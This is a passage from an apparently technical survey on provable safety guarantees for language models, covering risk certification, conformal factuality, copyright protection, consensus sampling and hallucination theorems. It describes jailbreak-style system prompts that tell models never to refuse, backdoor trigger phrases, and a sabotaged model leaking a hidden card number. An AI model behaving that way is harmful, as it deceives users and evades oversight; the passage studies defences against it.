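The check may be the weakest part of the guarantee. BEAVER accepts any deterministic check, including a neural classifier, and proves a bound on how often the classifier flags an output. In an earlier experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, BEAVER certified 243 as risky for Llama-3.1-8B when the classifier's cutoff was 0.4, but only 201 when it was 0.8. Both results are correct for the definition of toxicity set by the cutoff. The word list that Nazeri and colleagues used for explosives includes acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, so it would flag some harmless answers.

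A bound on real harm needs one more term:

P(harmful) ≤ P(the check fails the output) + P(the output is harmful but passes the check)

BEAVER can bound the first term. The second requires measuring how often the classifier misses harmful text in this particular model's outputs, since a low error rate on other text may not carry over.

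## Can a guarantee cover many prompts, including hostile ones?

A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to other prompts, but it can be extended in two ways. A distributional guarantee fixes a probability distribution over prompts and limits how often a prompt drawn from it leads to a bad output. A worst-case guarantee limits the probability of a bad output for every possible prompt.

The difference matters when somebody chooses the prompt to cause a failure. Suppose random prompts from some distribution lead to bad answers 0.1% of the time. That would be true if every prompt failed 0.1% of the time, or if one prompt in a thousand always failed and the rest never did. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can use it as often as they like and share it.

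A broader distribution doesn't solve this. Drawing 20 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce any hostile prompt of that length, but each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A model could fail on a trillion of them without any of them turning up in testing.

### Certificates for a stated distribution

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu et al., 2025) presents LLMCert-B, a test for social bias over a distribution of prompts. It starts with prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two requests to continue a sentence about a profession, one mentioning a man and the other a woman. LLMCert-B puts the same random prefix in front of each, and a separate program checks the pair of answers for bias. From the results for 50 random prefixes, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the probability of unbiased answers.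 Even if all 50 pairs are unbiased, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or about 93%.

The result depends heavily on which distribution the prefixes come from. One distribution consists of random tokens. Another mixes instructions from several known jailbreaks, which are prompts people wrote to get around a model's safety training, and changes some tokens at random. The table shows results for 250 sentences about professions. The last column averages the limits of the 250 certificates.

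| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, one fixed jailbreak | Certified interval, mixed jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date. But GPT-4's row still shows why a fixed list of test prompts can mislead. The original jailbreak hardly ever worked, while random variations on it were noticeably more effective. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that their certificates describe average behaviour under each distribution, not the worst prefix in it. Their bias detector agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases.

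Wadhwa and colleagues combine such sampling with BEAVER's bounds for single prompts. Each prompt in their distributions pairs a request with a system prompt that pushes the model to misbehave. A program builds the system prompt by randomly inserting sentences, such as an instruction never to refuse, into a paragraph that gives the model a role. The 300 prompts per task in the earlier BEAVER results were drawn at random from these distributions, so the number that BEAVER certified as risky (failing more than 10% of the time) gives a confidence interval for the share of such prompts in the whole distribution.

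| Task | Prompts in the distribution | Certified share of risky prompts, lowest model | Certified share, highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 10,000 | At least 42.6% | At least 48.2% |
| Secure code | 4,096 | At least 27.1% | At least 45.9% |
| Toxicity | 5,000 | At least 13.8% | At least 90.3% |

The introduction states that at least 42% of the contexts are risky on every task, but the paper's results support that figure only for privacy.

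BEAVER leaves some prompts undecided, so only the lower ends of these intervals bound the true share of risky prompts. On toxicity, it certified 54 of Qwen3-4B's 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, leaving 104 undecided. If all 104 were risky, the upper limit on the share of risky prompts in the distribution would be about 58%.

These distributions are small enough to check completely. At the reported speed of 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, BEAVER could process all 4,096 secure-code prompts in less than six hours. That would remove the sampling error for each prompt it managed to decide. The check would still cover only prompts built from this set of roles and sentences, and an attacker can write a new prompt.

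### Failures too rare to sample

Some researchers try to estimate failure rates too low to measure by sampling directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compare methods for this on small transformers. One family uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. Another family extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to the activity that would produce the rare output.

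Importance sampling had lower error than extrapolation. Its two versions had average error scores of 2.2 to 3.3 across eight kinds of input and two models. The better extrapolation method averaged 3.8 on one model and 4.9 on the other, and always guessing the same constant averaged 6.5 and 6.9.

Neither kind of estimate is a proof. Suppose two phrases make a model fail, and one appears with probability one in a million and the other with probability one in 10,000. If the new distribution often produces the rarer phrase but almost never the more common one, importance sampling will nearly always report about one in a million, which is 100 times too low. The estimate is correct when averaged over endless runs, but nobody can tell from a single run that it missed the more common phrase.

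*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2025 method, apparently by Jones and colleagues, as better suited to forecasting when rare failures will appear as use of a model grows. One way to forecast this is to estimate each tested prompt's failure probability and see how the largest probability rises with the number of prompts. If the largest is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts, 10⁻⁵ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000, the trend suggests about 1% among a million.

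That is useful for planning, but the trend may not continue. Two copies of a model could differ only in that one has a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes it misbehave. If no test prompt contains the phrase, both copies produce the same measurements and therefore the same forecast, which will be wrong for at least one of them once somebody uses the phrase. The same paper mentions proved guarantees for a related estimation method, but these apply to small networks with random weights and simple input distributions, not to trained language models.

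### Small changes to a known prompt

A modest kind of worst-case guarantee covers every prompt close to a given one. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) mentions two examples. Kumar and colleagues defend against a small number of token substitutions, and Casadio and colleagues certify robustness to small changes in the vectors representing the tokens.

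Such a neighbourhood can contain a huge number of prompts and still be a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10¹⁸ ways to change up to three tokens of a 20-token prompt, out of 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of that length. A request that an attacker rewrites from scratch is outside the certified region.

### A bound that does not depend on the prompt

To cover every prompt, one can compare the model with a second model that the attacker can't influence. Emde and colleagues use this idea in VALID, a system that keeps a chatbot to its subject. It combines a capable language model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted domain. G never sees the user's prompt. Given a prompt x, VALID works as follows:

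- L generates an answer y. Let N be its length in tokens.
- VALID releases y if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), where k is a fixed threshold.
- Otherwise it tries again. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. In any one attempt, L generates y with probability L(y | x). If y fails the test, VALID never releases it for this prompt. If y passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). In both cases the attempt releases y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y). There are at most T attempts, so

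P(VALID outputs y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The bound therefore holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

The bound is T · (2^k · g)^N, where N is the answer's length in tokens and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities G assigns to the tokens of y. The bound shrinks exponentially with length if 2^k · g is below 1 and excludes nothing if 2^k · g is above 1.

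For example, take k = 2 and T = 1, and suppose L gives each token of an answer probability 0.1. If the answer is on topic and G gives each token 0.05, L's probability per token is twice G's, which is below the permitted factor of 4, so VALID releases the answer. If the answer is off topic and G gives each token only 0.01, the factor is 10 and VALID rejects it. A different prompt might lower L's probability for the off-topic answer enough to pass the test, but then VALID outputs it with probability at most 0.04^N, which is about 10⁻¹⁴ for ten tokens but 0.000064 for three.

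### Refusals and remaining gaps

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that VALID wrongly refused 10% of on-topic texts. In all three domains, 95% of off-topic texts then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. The on-topic and off-topic bounds overlapped most for medical questions, largely because many off-topic answers were short.

With a tighter bound, VALID refuses more on-topic answers. In the medical test, with Llama-3-8B as L and a guide of 184 million parameters, limiting the probability of every off-topic answer in the test set to 10⁻⁵ meant refusing 15% of on-topic answers. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, the score fell from 73.4% without VALID to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰. An answer counted toward the score only if L chose the right option and VALID would have accepted the correct written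 answer.

These limits apply to individual answers, which is much weaker than limiting the chance of any off-topic answer. If 100,000 wordings each had a probability of 10⁻⁵, the chatbot would always produce one of them. Limiting the total would require adding up the individual limits, which the allowance for length makes nearly hopeless. With k = 2, the summed limit for all off-topic answers of 100 tokens could be as much as 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, times the total probability that G gives them. Emde and colleagues also can't list every forbidden answer, so they calculate the limit on a finite test set and use it as an approximation.

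G scores an answer without using the question, so it can miss a mismatch between the two. It gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about filing tax returns or taking showers, though the answer is good only for tax returns. G is also small and may give similar probabilities to a correct medical claim and its opposite. VALID can therefore restrict a model to medical topics without making its advice correct.

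### Comparison with a model that never saw the work

VALID adapts a method for preventing copyright infringement. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model p with a reference model s that had no access to a particular protected work. They call p k-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · s(y | x)

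The factor 2^k is the same for outputs of every length, so we can add up the inequality over all outputs that closely resemble the work. The probability that p copies the work is therefore at most 2^k times the probability that the reference model does so by chance. Unlike VALID's guide, the reference model sees the prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it, the reference model will copy the poem too, so the definition allows p to copy it.

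Training a separate reference model for every protected work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves so that each work is in only one of them, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the halves. For any work, one of the two never saw it. They then define

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the minimums over all outputs. Since p is at most q₁/Z and at most q₂/Z, it is near access-free with k = log₂(1/Z).

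Suppose each model recites a text from its own half 50% of the time, and the two models otherwise write the same way. The minimum is then zero for each memorised text, so the combined model never recites either one. In this case, Z is 0.5 and k is 1.

Vyas and colleagues applied this rule one token at a time to a pair of language models with 350 million parameters each. The average k was 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the average entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If every token matched these averages, a 100-token copy would be at most about 7 million times as likely as under the reference model, where its probability would be around 2⁻³²⁰. But the two models are likely to differ most on memorised passages, where the guarantee matters, so k may be far higher there than the average.

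### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-free models can reproduce their training data word for word. In the simplest case, a model answers prompt i with the i-th bit of its training data, while the reference model tosses a fair coin. The model gives the correct bit probability 1 and the reference gives it 1/2, so the model is near access-free with k = 1. Yet 8,000 prompts recover 1,000 characters of text. For smaller k, the model can favor the correct bit slightly, and the user can repeat each prompt until the bias is detectable.

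With the minimum rule, a single prompt can be enough to extract a protected work. Suppose the training method stores each work under a short description of its ideas, and the model recites the work when it receives that description. The model trained on the half of the data that contains the work gives it probability 1. The other model has nothing stored under that description, so it writes something ordinary and gives the work a tiny but positive probability. The minimum is then positive only for the protected work, and dividing by Z raises its probability to 1. The theorem still holds, but Z is so small that k is too large for the bound to be useful for this prompt.

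Cohen also reports a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that copying a work is still infringement even if one would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The method needs nearly all copies and adaptations of a work to be in the same half of the training data, which is hard to arrange for widely quoted works. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi built an attack that extracted protected images from such a system, though Cohen notes that they tested a modified version of the original algorithm.

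Cohen's alternative, clean-room protection, covers the user's whole conversation with the model. Under this guarantee, a user who would be unlikely to copy a work using a model that wasn't trained on it has a low risk of copying it with the actual model. Cohen proves that differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each training example, provides this protection if no protected expression appears in more than one example. The risk is then at most roughly e^ε · β · n, where ε is the privacy parameter, β is the user's chance of copying with a model that wasn't trained on the work, and n is the number of protected works in the data.

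With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, and considers the theorem mostly of theoretical interest.

### Requiring several models to agree

The minimum rule fails on Cohen's single prompt because it has to answer even when the two models have almost nothing in common. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, let the system decline instead. Their algorithm uses several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which:

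- Pick a model at random and let it generate an output y.
- Ask every model for its probability of producing y. Let a be the average of the s smallest answers and b the average of all of them.
- Release y with probability a/b. Otherwise start again, and decline after R rounds.

Each round generates y with probability b and releases it with probability a/b, so the round outputs y with probability a. This can't exceed the average probability that the s safe models assign to y. Summing this bound over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds shows that the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the safe models.

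Suppose one of three models has been sabotaged and always writes a particular program with a hidden flaw. If the other two would each write that program with probability 10⁻⁹, a round outputs it with probability 10⁻⁹. Nobody has to recognise the flaw or even define what counts as unsafe, so the guarantee also covers flaws that no inspection could find.

In exchange for the guarantee, the system sometimes declines to answer. It does so with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum of a over all outputs. Kalai and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter image generator and 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator, while the third hid a made-up credit card number in its images. The third source gave zero probability to every image except its own, so Z was almost exactly 1/2.

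| Rounds R | Refusals according to the formula | Refusals in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0% |

The system never released an image with a hidden number in 30 prompts, but with so few prompts, the upper confidence limit on the rate of such releases is still 12%. The test was also as easy as possible, because the two honest sources were the same model and agreed perfectly.

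Separately trained language models agree much less. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between two models (the sum over all outputs of the smaller of their two probabilities) may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. If the overlap halved every ten tokens, it would be about one in a million for a 200-token answer. With a hostile third model, the system would need about two million rounds on average to release anything, and the bound on its risk would be two million times the safe models' risk. The method is better suited to short answers, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula.

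Like near access-freeness, the guarantee weakens over many prompts. A sabotaged model can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret per response. With R = 4, that is about 2.3 bits, so the bound would allow the 67-bit card number to leak over 29 responses.

The guarantee covers every prompt only if the assumption holds for every prompt. The assumption is plausible for backdoors, since to break it an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in enough separately developed models to leave fewer than s safe. It is much less plausible for jailbreaks, because some work on many models. If a prompt makes all the models likely to produce harmful text, they will agree on it, and the system will release it.

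## What can be guaranteed about the truth of generated prose?

No program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is true. Translating the sentence into a formal statement is already difficult, as it was for program specifications. Even when the translation is exact, logic alone can't settle some questions, such as where Abraham Lincoln was born. For some kinds of exact statement, such as "this program eventually halts", truth is undecidable in general.

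The main substitute for a proof is to have people judge a sample of outputs and use statistics to draw conclusions about new ones. The resulting guarantee holds with a chosen probability. Several theorems about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a language model, also limit what any method can achieve. Some people cite these theorems as proof that hallucinations can never be eliminated.

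### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set of examples with known answers to turn a model's confidence values into a guarantee. For multiple-choice questions, the score of a question is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target for including the right answer, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the method returns every option whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, it returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

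The guarantee, known as coverage, is that the returned set contains the right answer with probability at least 90%. It assumes exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the 99 calibration questions and the new one are equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. Leaving ties aside, the proof is short:

- The new question's score is one of 100 scores, and by exchangeability it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
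- It is at or below the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its rank is 90 or lower.
- This happens with probability 90/100, and the returned set then includes the right answer.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. With n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Coverage is then k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If k is larger than n, no threshold is high enough and the method has to return every option, so a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 examples.

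The proof doesn't require a good model or a sensible score. A model that guesses at random gets the same coverage, but its prediction sets contain nearly all the options. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the coverage from one calibration set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

### Deleting claims until the rest is true

Free text has no short list of possible answers. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses this by making an answer less specific instead of returning a set of answers. Its method, conformal factuality, splits the model's answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. It then deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold and merges the rest into a new text.

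To set the threshold, people mark the claims in a calibration set of answers as true or false. An answer's score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it. Suppose an answer contains four claims with confidence 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the third is false. Its score is 0.6, because any threshold from 0.6 upwards removes the false claim. If the threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 scores, and that score is 0.75, the system keeps only the first claim and removes two true ones along with the false one.

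The rank argument applies unchanged. A new answer's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%, and in that case no false claim remains.

The proof also assumes that an empty answer counts as correct, because otherwise some answers might have no safe threshold. A system that always returns nothing therefore satisfies the guarantee, and Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold may be strict enough to leave an answer uninformative or empty. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the remaining claims address the question. For example, "Lincoln was the 16th president" would count as a correct answer to a question about where Lincoln was born.

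Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers, and they counted subjective claims as correct. They got the most useful confidence values by drawing five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many repeated the claim.

The method raised the share of biographies with no false claim from less than a third to about 80% by deleting roughly half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points by deleting a quarter of the claims. It achieved a similar gain on mathematics problems by deleting only about a tenth of the steps. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the prompts into calibration and test halves, the average share of error-free answers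 closely matched the target. Results for single splits varied by about 9 percentage points, which is unsurprising with 25 prompts in each half.

Deleting errors can leave a response that no longer answers the question, as happens in one of the mathematics problems. GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It wrote that i⁻²⁵ is i, when it is −i, and so gave the total as 3i instead of i. An error-free version can keep the correct steps for i⁵ and i⁴⁵ but has to drop the total, which was all the question asked for.

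### Some topics fare worse than the average

Coverage is an average over prompts. Suppose a threshold leaves 95% of answers about easy topics error-free but only 70% of answers about hard topics. If 80% of prompts are about easy topics, the average is 90% and a 90% guarantee holds, although people who ask about hard topics get answers with false claims six times as often.

Rubashevskii and colleagues measured this effect on eight topics, with 300 answers per topic from each model. They set a target of 80% for Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The table shows the share of error-free answers for six of the topics.

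| Topic | One threshold for all prompts | Adaptive threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% |
| Events | 74% | 78% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% |

Their adaptive method trains a small network on part of the calibration data to predict from the prompt how strict the threshold needs to be. The method divides each score by this prediction, then uses the rest of the calibration data to find a single threshold for the rescaled scores. Because the network is fixed before this last step, the scores remain exchangeable and the average guarantee holds however poor the predictions are.

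The improvement for individual topics was observed in experiments and does not follow from the theorem. Calibrating each topic separately would give a guarantee for each one, but someone would have to define the topics and label enough examples of each. Each guarantee would still hold only on average over the topic's prompts.

On Gemma-3 12B, both methods deleted about 81% of the correct claims and left fewer than five claims per answer on average. One answer in five could still contain a false claim, with no indication of which one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the claims as correct or incorrect, so the guarantee concerns those labels. In a check of 40 claims, the labels mostly agreed with human judgements, and most of the disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as incorrect.

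### A change of settings can break the guarantee

Exchangeability can fail even when neither the questions nor the model's weights change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the settings used to run the model. They combined three number formats (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice and classification tasks.

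Changing a model's temperature can change whether a fixed threshold includes the right answer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last is right. Its score is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.85 includes it. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This raises the right answer's score to 0.89, so the same threshold excludes it.

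In the main test, the deployed models used the 4-bit format at temperature 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column uses the worst calibration setting for each model.

| Dataset | Calibrated with the deployed settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
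| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth dataset, the average effect was only a few percentage points. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of the settings that predicts how much a given change lowers coverage. Some mismatches raised coverage.

The safest repair is to calibrate separately for every setting that might be used and apply the largest threshold. The guarantee then holds under each of those settings, but the returned sets are larger. Calibrating once on a mixture of settings isn't enough, and gave only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. Doula and Mühlhäuser didn't test claim deletion, but the proof for claim deletion relies on the same assumption, so anyone who changes the model's settings or how confidence is computed should calibrate again.

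### Corrections for new kinds of prompt

Prompts often change after calibration. In the earlier example with easy and hard topics, coverage would fall from 90% to 75% if the share of easy prompts fell from 80% to 20%. If the topics stay the same and only their proportions change, reweighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, do this with a classifier that estimates which topic a new prompt belongs to, and they give more weight to calibration examples from the likelier topics. They prove that coverage holds if the classifier gives the best possible probabilities. A version that averages the estimates over all the test prompts needs only the weaker condition that the classifier's average estimates equal the true topic shares on every mixture of topics that may occur. None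 of these theorems covers a topic missing from the calibration data.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, address larger changes, such as calibrating on one school subject and using the model on another. They need unlabelled prompts from the new subject. A classifier learns to distinguish these from the calibration prompts, and calibration prompts that look more like the new subject receive more weight. Their theorem states that

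P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α − the average of Σ πᵢ · dᵢ

Here πᵢ is the weight of calibration example i, and the distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when that example and the new one are swapped. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero, and the usual guarantee holds. If the weighted sum averages 0.1, a target of 90% guarantees only 80%. Nobody can calculate the distances without correct answers for the new subject, so the theorem shows when the correction works but doesn't give users a number they can rely on.

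Lin and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For every model, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target on some pairs. The correction raised every model's median coverage and helped most where coverage had been lowest, but it also made the prediction sets somewhat larger. The questions were multiple-choice, and Lin and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work.

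Reweighting can't repair every kind of shift. Suppose prompts about a new drug look just like the calibration prompts about older ones, but the model is confidently wrong about the new drug. The classifier can't distinguish the two sets of prompts, so the weights stay the same and the threshold is too lenient.

### The diagonal argument

Conformal methods accept a certain rate of errors. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, ask whether any training method could eliminate errors altogether, and prove that none can in the following setting:

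- A language model is a program that always halts and returns one string for each input. Each stage of its training counts as a separate program.
- The truth is a function f that gives exactly one correct output for each input.
- A model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f on at least one input.
- Some procedure can list all the models under consideration, at all their stages, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. It can also list all inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

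The proof then constructs a truth function that contradicts every model in the list. For each i, it defines f(sᵢ) as some string other than hᵢ(sᵢ). With three models and one-word answers, this might look as follows:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₀ | **red** | blue | red |
| h₁ | blue | **blue** | red |
| h₂ | red | red | **blue** |
| f | blue | red | red |

Each entry of f differs from the bold entry above it, so every model is wrong on at least one input. A variant defines f(sᵢ) as a string that differs from the answers of all the models h₀ to hᵢ, so each model hₖ is wrong on infinitely many inputs, namely every input from sₖ onwards.

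The mathematics is correct, and most of the premises are harmless. The proof assumes that each question has only one right answer, but the argument also works with a set of acceptable answers. The weak point is that the proof first fixes the models and then builds a truth, f, to contradict them, whereas facts such as the capital of France don't depend on what any model answers. And if a program can list the models, a program can also compute f, so some program outside the list answers all of these questions correctly.

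The theorem rules out a training method that would produce a perfect model for every possible truth function, but it allows a model that is perfect for one particular truth function, such as whether a string of brackets is balanced. Xu and colleagues conclude that errors are unavoidable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. That follows only if people actually ask some questions whose answers behave like f, which the diagonal construction doesn't show.

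Xu and colleagues exempt systems that receive information about f from elsewhere, for example from a database. Whether a system is exempt depends on what the source contains. A model with a calculator attached is just a larger program, so the construction can also produce an f that this program gets wrong.

Other arguments use questions whose answers don't depend on the model. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, consider a model that must answer "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether a program halts. If it were wrong in only finitely many cases, a programmer could store the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for all others. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model is wrong in infinitely many cases. The theorem applies only if the model has to choose one of the two answers. A model that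 can also write "I don't know" could avoid errors by answering "yes" or "no" only when it has a proof.

Mohsin and colleagues also use a counting argument about memory. c bits can describe at most 2ᶜ different models, while m yes-or-no questions have 2ᵐ possible answer keys. If m exceeds c by 20, at most about one answer key in a million has a matching model. A model therefore can't store more unrelated facts than it has room for, but it can still look facts up or decline to answer.

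### Infinitely many errors can be very unlikely

An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If we number the inputs from 0 and give input i probability 1/2^(i+1), the infinitely many inputs from number 20 onwards have a total probability of about one in a million.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. For any truth function with at least one acceptable answer per input, and any distribution over prompts, their training method pushes the probability of an error below any chosen positive value, with any chosen confidence below 100%, given enough training data. The training answers must all be acceptable, and the training prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use.

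The proof uses a model that memorises every question in a sample with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. Almost all of the probability belongs to prompts up to some length, and there are only finitely many of those, so a large enough sample contains nearly all the prompts that people are likely to use. The model still makes infinitely many errors, as the diagonal argument requires, but people hardly ever encounter them.

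The amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. For prompts of up to 100 characters from a 27-character alphabet, the formula gives more than 10¹⁴⁴ examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. They use the theorem only to argue that when errors are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

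That reply succeeds against the claim that the diagonal argument makes frequent errors unavoidable. It provides no usable guarantee for a trained model.

### Facts that appear only once

A different kind of theorem gives a lower bound on how often a model errs. Kalai and Vempala proved the first such bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The bound applies to facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know".

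The argument starts from Alan Turing's estimate that if 20% of the items in a sample occur exactly once, the next item drawn has about a 20% chance of being new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday doesn't appear at all, and a model that guesses those birthdays will almost always be wrong.

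Let s be the share of training examples whose question has an answer only once in the data, N the number of training examples, and E the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With probability at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364, and with s = 20% and δ = 0 the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples. With a million examples it is less than 8%, and with 10,000 it is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm with δ = 0 and an error rate close to s, so the bound can't be much higher.

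To define δ, take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Then δ is the difference between how often the model produces such answers and how often they occur in the training distribution. Suppose that text always states the birthday when asked, and that the model knows the answer to 80% of questions. It can treat the other 20% in two ways:

| Response to unknown birthdays | Error rate | Confident answers from the model | The same answers in the text | δ |
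| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses all 365 dates equally often | 19.9% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 100% | 80% | 20 percentage points |

The abstaining model makes no errors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the model's δ cancels s. The theorem rules out a model that is calibrated in this sense, never errs, and faces many questions about facts it hasn't seen.

### Why generating is harder than judging

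The birthday bound is a special case of a more general inequality in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from an error-free training distribution and the other half are random errors. One can use the language model to take this test by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is now the total number of possible errors. Let V be the number of valid statements, and r the rate of wrong verdicts on the test. Then

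error rate ≥ 2r − V/E − δ

The proof counts the two kinds of wrong verdict:

- Each error that the test wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/E under the model. The accepted share of all errors is therefore no larger than the model's probability of producing one of them.
- The rejected share of valid statements differs by at most δ from the model's total probability of producing anything that the test rejects. That total consists of rejected errors and rejected valid statements, and the latter contribute at most V/E.

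Adding the two shares gives 2r on one side, and at most the model's error rate plus V/E + δ on the other.

The inequality applies to any kind of error, including errors that a better model design can remove. For example, Kalai and colleagues consider a model that predicts the next word from only the last two. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If it must continue with "her mind" or "his mind" and both openings are equally common, a variant of the theorem shows that it is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this limit.

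These bounds matter more when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If δ weren't zero, rescaling the probabilities of all the confident answers by a common factor would improve the predictions, so training should already have made that change. The next stage can increase δ because it rewards answers for qualities other than how well they predict text. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

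The original framework also defines "fact" unusually. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents can produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would be a hallucination.

### What abstention can achieve

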